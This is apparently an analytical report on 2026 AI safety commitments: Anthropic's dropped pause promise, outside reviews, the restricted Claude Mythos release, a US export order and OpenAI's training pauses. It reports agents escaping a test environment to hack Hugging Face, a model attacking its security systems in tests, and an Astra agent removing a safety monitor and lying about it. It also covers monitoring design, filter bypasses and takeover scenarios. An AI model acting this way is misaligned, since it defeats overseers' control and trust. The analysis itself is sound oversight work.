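The filters on Claude Opus 4 were a small enough burden that Anthropic switched them on without proof that the model needed them. The same staged safety policy also contained a promise that could have become a very large burden. In September 2023, Anthropic promised that if a model was about to reach a new level of danger without the safeguards for that level, the company would stop training and releasing models until the safeguards were ready. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, having never paused under it.

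A developer that promises to pause keeps its whole lead, whereas a delay uses some of it up. But the developer deliberately gives up the choice of carrying on once the trigger is met. In the ten-week example, a developer that makes the promise in spring still has all ten weeks in autumn, but can't decide freely then whether to use them.

### Why give up a choice?

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how people can gain by having fewer options. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy has to expect a fight and may withdraw. This works only if the enemy knows the bridge is gone and the army can't quickly rebuild it.

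Promises are harder to make credible than threats, because someone whose promise works must still keep it, usually after the other side has done its part, while a threat that works never has to be carried out. Schelling therefore counted it as an advantage that a party can be sued. A company that no one could sue would find it hard to borrow money, because no lender would believe its promise to repay.

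The social theorist Jon Elster studied people who bind themselves against their own later wishes. His example in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) is Odysseus, who wanted to hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast and block their own ears with wax, so that his pleas would not move them. For Elster, binding oneself means setting up something in the outside world that will hold later, so a firm resolution does not count.

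In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster became more doubtful about extending the idea of self-binding from people to constitutions. People who write constitutions often want to bind others, and a society has no outside party to enforce its commitments. Constitutions partly make up for this by requiring long delays or large majorities for amendments.

Even a sincere promise may look wrong when the time comes to keep it, either because the temptation it was meant to resist has arrived or because circumstances have changed so much that keeping it would do harm. The two can be hard to tell apart. Whether a rival one month behind is a temptation or a change of circumstances depends on whether the promise was meant to hold under competition.

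### From a duty to a set of goals

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the 2023 original as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The original defined levels of capability and the protections each required. As GovAI explains, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the next level's protections in place before its models reached that level. The policy specified the second and third levels in detail but left the fourth and later ones largely blank, so nobody could say in 2023 what protections Anthropic would need to avoid a pause at those levels.

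The first big revision, in October 2024, kept the duty to pause but changed some of the triggers. Anthropic had treated a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without human help as a reason for stronger safeguards, but now decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, called only for more testing. It also added a trigger for models that could greatly speed up AI research. The revision was stricter than the original in one respect, because staff now had to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each trigger.

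Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic replaced the general duty to pause with a published roadmap of safety goals, and it grades its own progress toward them. It can change the goals, though it says it will try not to weaken one just because it is failing to reach it. Every three to six months, it also publishes a risk report assessing how dangerous its models are and whether their benefits justify the risk. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint a majority of the directors, must both approve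 the report.

Outside experts must review a risk report if it covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. For now, Version 3.0 defines a highly capable model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year.

Some duty to delay survives in an appendix, with conditions attached:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
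|---|---|---|
| It has or will very soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor soon will | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it has the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can show that its risks are contained | To match or exceed their reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

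Under the promise in the first row, Anthropic would slow down as far as its lead allowed and then resume, whether or not the danger had passed. The 2023 promise did not let Anthropic resume just because it had used up its lead.

### Anthropic's reasons

The policy's main argument is that the public faces the combined risk from all developers. If one stops while others continue, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. An executive told *Time*, in a remark quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

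In Gan's model with a Chinese follower, a ceiling on monthly risk that applied only to the leader backfired in this way, but a year's pause by the leader alone did not. The second result assumes the leader is far enough ahead to pause that long. Anthropic's worry is more convincing if the lead is only two or three months.

The second reason was that it was hard to confirm when a model had reached a trigger. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out how much its models helped with biology, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time such studies ended. A company that is unsure can still add a filter to its own product, but as Anthropic explained when it announced version 3.0, this uncertainty makes a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. Anthropic had hoped each trigger would help it make that case.

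Anthropic had also expected more from governments. In 2023 it planned on the world seeing the danger by the time models reached the higher levels, and on governments helping with measures no company could manage alone, such as security against the most capable foreign intelligence services. The research organisation RAND called that security "currently not possible". If a later level had required it, Anthropic might have had to stop until the government agreed to help.

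California, New York and the European Union later began to require developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, and Anthropic credits policies like its own with helping to shape these rules. But a rival can publish a plan and keep training. In Anthropic's view, US federal attention moved towards competitiveness and growth.

Anthropic could have kept the promise in name by defining the fourth and fifth levels so loosely that it was sure to pass. It rejected that option because it went against the spirit of the policy. Dropping the promise openly was more honest and let critics see what had changed.

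### What the critics say

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, writes that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He reads the new policy as a plan of action, and because Anthropic can change it at any time, he thinks everything depends on trusting the company.

Critics can fairly reply to the argument about rivals that competition was foreseeable when Anthropic made its promise. OpenAI had already released GPT-4, and no company had stopped when the 2023 open letter asked for a pause. A promise to pause matters most when rivals are close and stopping is expensive, so one that lapses under those conditions was never a reserve measure that anyone could count on.

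Anthropic may also have benefited from the promise before it had to give up anything. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. He does not say that the promise to pause was one of those practices. If it was, Anthropic kept the recruits without having to pause, which is the temptation Schelling described.

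The promise had effects while it was in force. Anthropic says it made the company treat the third level's safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and within months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies. A self-interested developer will keep a promise as long as keeping it hurts it less than breaking it would. That was true of some filters and extra security, but probably not of a pause with no end date.

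Breaking the promise seems to have cost Anthropic little money. In November 2026 a group that included Oliver Hart, who won a Nobel prize for work on contracts, signed a statement that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the signatories questioned the changes to its policy. Anthropic began trading on the stock market the day after the statement was signed. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that it had raised a record $81.3 billion. That figure would not reflect any loss of trust among researchers and officials.

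### Outside review as a substitute

Review by independent experts is the part of the new policy most like Elster's crew, because the reviewers do not work for Anthropic. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and their risks, has tested how well such review works.

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, covers the danger that a model might be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic argues that models are unlikely to be able to do much harm in secret, that hidden and severe misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring would probably limit the damage if such misalignment occurred. It rated the risk as low, up from very low in February.

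In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

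This agreement is worrying because an argument that rests on the limits of today's models gets weaker with each new model, and Anthropic is working to remove those limits. If safeguards and alignment do not improve quickly enough to replace that argument, a later report may have no good argument left. The old policy would then have required a pause, whereas the new one requires Anthropic to describe the risk and explain why it is going ahead.

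The terms of the review also fell short of those version 3.0 sets for a full review, under which experts are free to publish anything that is not confidential. Here Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But they worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight.

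An earlier review shows that criticism can change what Anthropic publishes, though a reviewer has no power to stop a training run. In February Anthropic argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the argument did not adequately support its conclusion. In May METR (2026) published this review alongside an updated one, which took account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the report.

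### A trigger met by forecast

By autumn, the trigger closest to being met was the one for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times between April and July, and the policy now had two tests for this trigger. One was whether a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other was whether the pace of progress had doubled, so that one year brought as much as two otherwise would have, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase.

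METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. As Luisa Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess was that by October the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the danger from July's models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

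Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that by METR's calculation the private version of the August report implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, against a threshold of two. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed it by July. A difference of 0.03 cannot justify either stopping or continuing when the uncertainty is so much larger. This supports Anthropic's complaint about ambiguous triggers, but it is a weaker reason for dropping the duty to pause, because the old policy already required caution in doubtful cases, as with Opus 4. Applied to a pause, that rule would have meant stopping because the threshold might have been crossed, which no company is keen to do.

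Anthropic gave its own account in filings with the American securities regulator before selling shares. On 26 October it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, in the passage Zinner quotes, it stated that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. It had not found that any current model met the threshold. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), the Financial Times reported on the eve of the listing that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. That report appears to refer to this step.

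Acting on a forecast was sensible because progress can be measured only after the research behind it is done. A developer that waits for proof may find that the next acceleration has already begun.

The consequences of activation were fairly mild, and none of Anthropic's plans for this threshold is a pause. It plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans to do ambitious security research, test its models' alignment systematically, and attack its own filters more effectively than its paid outside testers do. It had completed the attacks on its filters in October, but in November it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* also reports that, according to the filing, Anthropic did not expect to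 be able to let Claude safely design its successors without meaningful human oversight, and was considering a change to the policy to keep people in control.

Dropping the promise may have made this declaration easier. Under the old policy, the declaration might have led to a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to make it. GovAI criticised this perverse incentive. In November 2026, Anthropic could make the declaration nine days before its shares began trading and continue working. It also had a legal reason to be frank, because investors can sue over a misleading prospectus. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's website.

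Readers cannot check the forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He promised a fuller report on where the company stood in relation to its policy.

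### Would a different promise have lasted?

A conditional promise, to pause if rivals do, would probably have lasted, but it might never have led to a pause. Suppose that two developers each value a joint pause at 3, a race at 1, and pausing alone at 0. The result depends on how much a developer gains by racing while the other pauses:

- If that is worth 2, each would rather join a pause than exploit it. Conditional promises are enough, provided each can see what the other is doing.
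- If it is worth 4, each does better by racing whatever the other does. An unconditional promise leaves its maker with 0, and a conditional one leaves both racing at 1. A penalty of more than 1 for breaking an agreed pause would make the pause hold.

The condition gets harder to meet as the number of developers grows. If there were five competitors, each with an independent 80 percent chance of meeting the standard in the appendix's second row, all five would meet it only about a third of the time. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post on techtrenches.dev, makes the same complaint about an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down if every rival did, calling it one that "never has to be kept". The appendix's first row applies only if no competitor is close, which Anthropic could hardly claim in November, when OpenAI's models were about as capable as its own.

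Anthropic might not welcome even a joint pause. Amodei calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead and partly because he thinks developers can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks him whether he would want an indefinite pause if everyone relevant took part. If the answer is no, the 2023 promise failed for a more basic reason than competition, and a treaty among rivals would not have saved it.

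Anthropic could have made its promise harder to withdraw. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. A change can take effect the day Anthropic publishes it. A six-month notice period, or a veto for the trust, would have been closer to the safeguards Elster found in constitutions. But even the trust is not secure, because the seven founders can dissolve it if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders support them. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could in principle override the trust this way in a dispute over delaying a model by a couple of months.

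A law would have a better chance, because it could bind competitors and would not depend on Anthropic's consent. But it would have to set the safety standard itself, because a company that is only required to publish a plan can submit a modest one. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin accuses Anthropic of doing this. The company wrote a compliance framework separate from its safety policy, and Calvin says the framework has no binding provisions on models the company uses internally. Amodei now wants legislation that includes outside evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself and rules on the overall pace of development. His request is consistent with the reasons Anthropic gave for dropping its promise, since such a law would also restrain its rivals.

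Meanwhile, Anthropic has begun to slow down voluntarily. It delayed a training run, and at the end of November it paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Evidently, a developer can pause for a while without a standing promise to do so. Amodei nevertheless made a new promise on the day of the listing, saying that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe and will stay under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). Unlike the policy's appendix, this pledge makes no exception for competitors. It also has no specified trigger, and Anthropic itself will judge when it is confident enough.

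## Claude Mythos: holding a model back from general release

Anthropic's staff began using a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 24 February 2026, according to AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post by a writer at the AI Futures Project. The company's policy without a general duty to pause took effect the same day. Anthropic kept the model from the public but continued to use it and to train models. It gave up revenue but, like OpenAI with GPT-2, hardly any of its lead. The post argues that the restriction may do more harm than good, although it looks like a precaution with little downside.

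### What Anthropic feared, and who got access

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, described Mythos Preview as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. In a few weeks it had found thousands of flaws that the software's makers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's account to complete control of the machine.

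An attacker could use this ability as easily as a defender, so Anthropic gave defenders access first through Project Glasswing. The project began with eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally, but it hoped to release models of the same class once it had filters against misuse.

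| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Mythos Preview | Anthropic's staff |
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview | About 150 more, in over 15 countries |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | The public, with filters |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | Existing partners, with some filters lifted |
| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No customers |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 | Some American organisations |
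| 1 July | Fable 5 | The public again |
| 21 August | Mythos 5 | Business customers, but only through a tool that scans their code |
| 6 October | Mythos 5.1 | Security professionals who pass a check, in three tiers |
| November | Fable 5.2 | The public, with filters |
| November | Mythos 5.2 | Security teams that pass a check |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. When a filter flags a request to Fable 5 about hacking, an older model answers instead. Anthropic rated Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. So for most purposes, the public waited fifteen weeks for what Anthropic's staff already had. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that with Fable 5.1, in September, some users could expect about 60 percent fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity filters.

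### The argument against delaying only public release

AI Futures Notes tentatively recommends that a developer not delay public release unless it also slows development and its own use of the model. The argument starts from a simple picture of how an AI takeover might happen. A company uses a new AI system in its own research, where the system helps build a stronger successor. The company then releases the successor to the public. If the successor wants to take over and is able to, it does. Otherwise it goes to work on the company's research, and the cycle repeats.

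The takeover would come after a public release, but the author would step in before the usual point for pre-release testing, when the company first lets an AI system do its research. The successor's goals depend on the system that built it. If that system was misaligned, or loyal only to a few people, the successor may be too, and once it exists, people would find its release very hard to stop. An AI system capable of taking over might also be able to behave well in tests, outmanoeuvre the people who want to hold it back, or escape from the company's computers. Competition would push the company to release something so useful, and thieves might copy the weights.

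Delaying release also widens the gap between the models a company uses and those available to everyone else. Suppose a company releases each model four months after its staff start using it, and they continue their research with its help in the meantime. If progress becomes twice as fast, the four-month delay creates as large a gap as an eight-month delay did before. This example is realistic, given METR's October estimate of Anthropic's speed-up. The gap grows further if stronger models need longer testing, or if a company stops releasing them for a while, as Anthropic did at the end of November.

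When a company holds a model back, people outside it judge AI by models that are well out of date. In *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, only the leading company and a few senior officials see AI research take off, which is one reason nobody acts effectively. Outside safety researchers can't study the newest models or use them in their work, and people with access gain power over people without it. A company can share a model with selected partners, but the author guesses that this misses most of the benefit of general release, because wide use shows what a model can do and makes the public aware of it.

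The author sees an advantage in delaying release because rivals also go without the model. Rivals can use a public model to speed up their research, or train their own models on its answers. This brings dangerous AI closer and shrinks the leader's lead, which the author calls plausibly the biggest drawback of public release. A developer that wants to save its lead for a later danger therefore has a reason to withhold its best model.

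The author also grants that delay reduces misuse by criminals and terrorists over the following weeks or months. The effect over one to five years is less clear, because defenders also learn from using the models, and a sudden jump in what the public can use may be more dangerous than steady improvement. To the author, Mythos did not seem to pose a significant risk of global catastrophe, so it would probably have been best to release it soon after training. The author thinks companies should publicly release models that can nearly or fully automate AI research before using them for that research, which is the opposite of what Anthropic did with Mythos.

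Some laws may also encourage companies to use a model internally before releasing it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a transparency report, including an assessment of catastrophic risk, before publicly releasing a frontier model. The author worries that rules like this delay public release while leaving companies free to use the model internally, but is far from confident that the rules do net harm.

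Restricting Mythos left the public better informed than the general argument suggests, because Anthropic announced the model and published test results, but outsiders could not check those results properly. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and objected that Anthropic withheld the details. One reader replied that without those details, Schneier could not know how Mythos compared either. A general release would have let Schneier test the claim himself. The results from outside Anthropic mostly count against him. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks. With Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many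 as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

### Time to repair software

Anthropic delayed the release mainly so that defenders could fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. By 22 May, the first partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, according to an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Companies could repair their own code quickly. Palo Alto Networks, for instance, put more than five times as many fixes as usual into its latest release.

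Fixes came much more slowly in open-source software, which anyone can use and change and which volunteers often maintain. Mythos Preview had flagged 6,202 flaws as serious in more than 1,000 such projects. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of them and found that 91 percent were real and 62 percent were serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked the company to send its reports more slowly.

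The list of unrepaired flaws kept growing. According to Anthropic's (2026) running count, by 2 November the company had reported 5,087 open-source flaws of all severities, found by Mythos and other Claude models. It knew of fixes for 629, or about one in eight. Each fix still protects people, and the most dangerous flaws may have been among the first fixed. But if Anthropic had waited for defenders to finish the repairs, Fable 5 would still have been unavailable in November.

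Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June, that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built strong enough safeguards. A week later it judged its own filters robust enough and ended the wait by releasing Fable 5. Paid outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a general method of unlocking hacking help and had found none, though the AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. The quick change of judgement looks odd, but staff may have been finishing the safeguards on 2 June.

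Anthropic could have had cyber filters ready sooner, and not having them prolonged the restriction on Mythos. Opus 4.6, its best public model when it announced Mythos, had no filter that blocked hacking requests, though Anthropic had been running biological weapons filters on its strongest models for almost a year. Hacking is hard to filter because, as with biology, honest and harmful questions overlap. But with a rough cyber filter in February, Anthropic could have released Mythos's other abilities weeks earlier, using the approach it eventually took with Fable 5.

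### Choosing who goes first

A restricted release also lets a developer decide who benefits first. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, and that OpenAI vets security researchers for its own models in a similar way. The organisations Anthropic added in June included suppliers of power, water and health care, and Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to choose, but leaving the choice to a private company is a mild version of the concentration of power that AI Futures Notes raises as a concern.

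Anthropic's control was also imperfect from the start. The Sociable's *Unauthorized access to Anthropic’s Mythos model raises AI security concerns*, citing Bloomberg, describes how a small group in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement, reportedly through an outside supplier. The group did not use it for hacking, and Anthropic found no sign of a breach in its own systems. Someone with such access can use the model only until the company notices, but each added partner or supplier gives outsiders another possible route to the model.

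By August, Anthropic had found a way to share the benefits with less risk. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that customers can have Mythos 5 scan their own code and list the flaws with suggested repairs. Customers never talk to the model directly, so they can't ask it for a program that exploits those flaws. Such a tool reaches many more defenders but teaches outsiders little about what else the model can do.

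### What a developer can take back

A developer can release a withheld model later, but it cannot recall published weights, because anyone may have kept a copy. OpenAI published the full GPT-2 weights only at the end of its staged release in 2019. Anthropic offers Fable 5 through its own and its partners' servers, so it can still tighten a filter or switch the model off.

But even then, an attacker keeps any flaws the model has found, and a rival keeps the answers it has collected for training. Anthropic therefore also filters out attempts to copy Fable 5's abilities and stores customers' conversations for 30 days to look for misuse. It acknowledged that the storage rule was unpopular with business customers.

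A developer's option to wait also runs out eventually. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, possibly without filters. Once one of them releases such a model, attackers no longer need Anthropic's. The test scores in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* suggest that the forecast was about right. On one cybersecurity test Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber 61 percent, though the two companies' models faced different tasks. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which is below the Mythos class, scored 67.6 percent without its filters. Holding back a model gives months of protection at most, and a developer benefits most if it uses that time to build filters and repair the worst flaws.

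### The order of 12 June

Three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government forced it off the market. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before the company exported or transferred its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The rule covered access by any foreign citizen, including Anthropic employees in the United States who were foreign citizens. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter had arrived at 5:21 p.m. that day and gave no details of the security concern.

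Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon. They had prompted Fable 5 in a way that made it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic gave other models the same tasks, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, attackers could still get the same help from other models when Fable 5 was switched off. The company warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

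The government wanted the problem fixed quickly. InfoQ (2026) quotes David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, as hoping that Anthropic would do so and Fable would go "back into general release". Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the public could use Fable 5 again the next day, after almost three weeks without it.

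The order may also have slowed work inside Anthropic, since it barred foreign staff from the models. In this respect it was closer than Anthropic's own restriction to the recommendation in AI Futures Notes, although it did not stop the company from developing new models.

### Does a developer's restraint bring on regulation?

Anthropic's caution may have made the order more likely. For two months it had told officials and the public that a model like Mythos could do severe damage without safeguards, so news that someone had got past the safeguards was certain to alarm them. It had also spent the ten weeks before 30 June working with the government on the approach behind an executive order on AI security. CyberScoop notes that the president signed that executive order on 2 June, hours after Anthropic announced the Glasswing expansion.

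Timing alone does not show that Anthropic's restraint led to either measure. Officials had good reason to worry about a model that could find ways into every major operating system, regardless of how Anthropic released it. DW reports that they also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, which suggests they were reacting at least partly to what the models could do.

The June order counts against the idea that Anthropic's example would lead to better rules. It took effect at once, applied to only one company and distinguished between people by nationality, which has little to do with whether someone will misuse a model. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish the order. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that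 other agencies had not reviewed it and that the law did not require them to.

The talks that followed may lead to a common scale for judging how serious a method of bypassing a model's filters is. Anthropic is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft has four criteria: how much ability an attacker gains beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack the method helps with, how little skill it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would score low on at least the first. If officials had had such a scale in June, they might have asked for a repair and left the model running. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, and to provide staff to help with the testing.

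These improvements are hard to credit to Anthropic's restraint, because the company made the promises while it was trying to get its models back. Just before the controls ended, Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had to do to satisfy the government. Anthropic's nearly two years of work with government testers may have helped end the dispute quickly, but a company without that history might have settled just as fast by agreeing to the same terms.

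The evidence is not enough to tell whether a developer's restraint makes government intervention more likely or better designed. It would help to compare Anthropic with a developer that released an equally capable model without restrictions under the same government. OpenAI does not fit, because it was already vetting users of its strongest cybersecurity models. Records of why officials acted on 12 June would be more useful, particularly if they showed whether Anthropic's warnings in April had changed how officials read Amazon's report.

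## The training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic kept training new models while it withheld Claude Mythos. Later in 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic delayed training. OpenAI paused twice in about ten weeks, which allows a comparison of a first and second pause at the same company.

### What set off OpenAI's first pause

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had lowered its usual safeguards for the test. In late September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, still considered the incident the most severe the company had seen.

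OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or reach the internet, then let each kind of work resume once it met new controls. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. That pause lasted two weeks and covered the models OpenAI meant to release next. The company announced the pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and said its largest planned training run was still on hold.

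By then OpenAI was also worried about Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 7 August, it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. This level is a trigger in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's staged safety policy. A model reaches this level if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and exploit them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system given only a general goal.

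The framework also has a lower threshold, called High. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a High model could make existing routes to severe harm worse, while a Critical model could open new ones. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also requires them during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release the model. If those safeguards fall short, OpenAI must therefore pause the affected work until they are adequate.

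The policy sets no length for such a delay, and OpenAI decides when it ends. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. AI News reported that another clause lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI did not cite that clause in its August posts.

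It is unclear how much of the August slowdown the framework caused. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) links the pause to the Critical trigger. But the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) dates the halt to July, and OpenAI later wrote that the two weeks followed the Hugging Face incident, so the pause seems to have begun before anyone knew that Astra might be Critical. The trigger's clearest effect was on Astra. From 7 August, OpenAI paused any internal work with the model that did not meet its stricter controls and began monitoring every use of Astra with tools.

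On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical. Its doubt about the model had proved justified within 25 days, and Astra was under tighter control during that time. Anthropic had earlier acted on a similar doubt about Claude Opus 4, but it never established whether that model needed its filters.

### What two weeks bought

OpenAI used the first pause to separate its research systems from the internet and from one another, so that a break-in to one would not give access to the others. It also widened its monitoring, which had concentrated on the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest.

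In the new monitoring system, small detectors read the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything worrying to larger AI systems, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a possible problem. If the alert concerns a serious breach, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is false. If they can't, they should stop the activity.

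OpenAI estimates that its new safety monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used for the work it covers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company will not bill customers for it. The computing overhead of Anthropic's biological filters started at a similar level and then shrank. OpenAI's overhead may also fall, but its monitors have to follow an agent through long tasks, so the reduction could be smaller.

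Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own tests. It refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, while Sol refused 59 percent. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and left them a tempting way to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried this in 56 percent of runs without its production safeguards, and Astra never did.

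The pause does not fully explain this, because OpenAI also describes Astra as the result of several long-running lines of alignment research. A test modelled on a past failure is also a poor way to predict the next one. In October, OpenAI disclosed that an Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

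### The second pause

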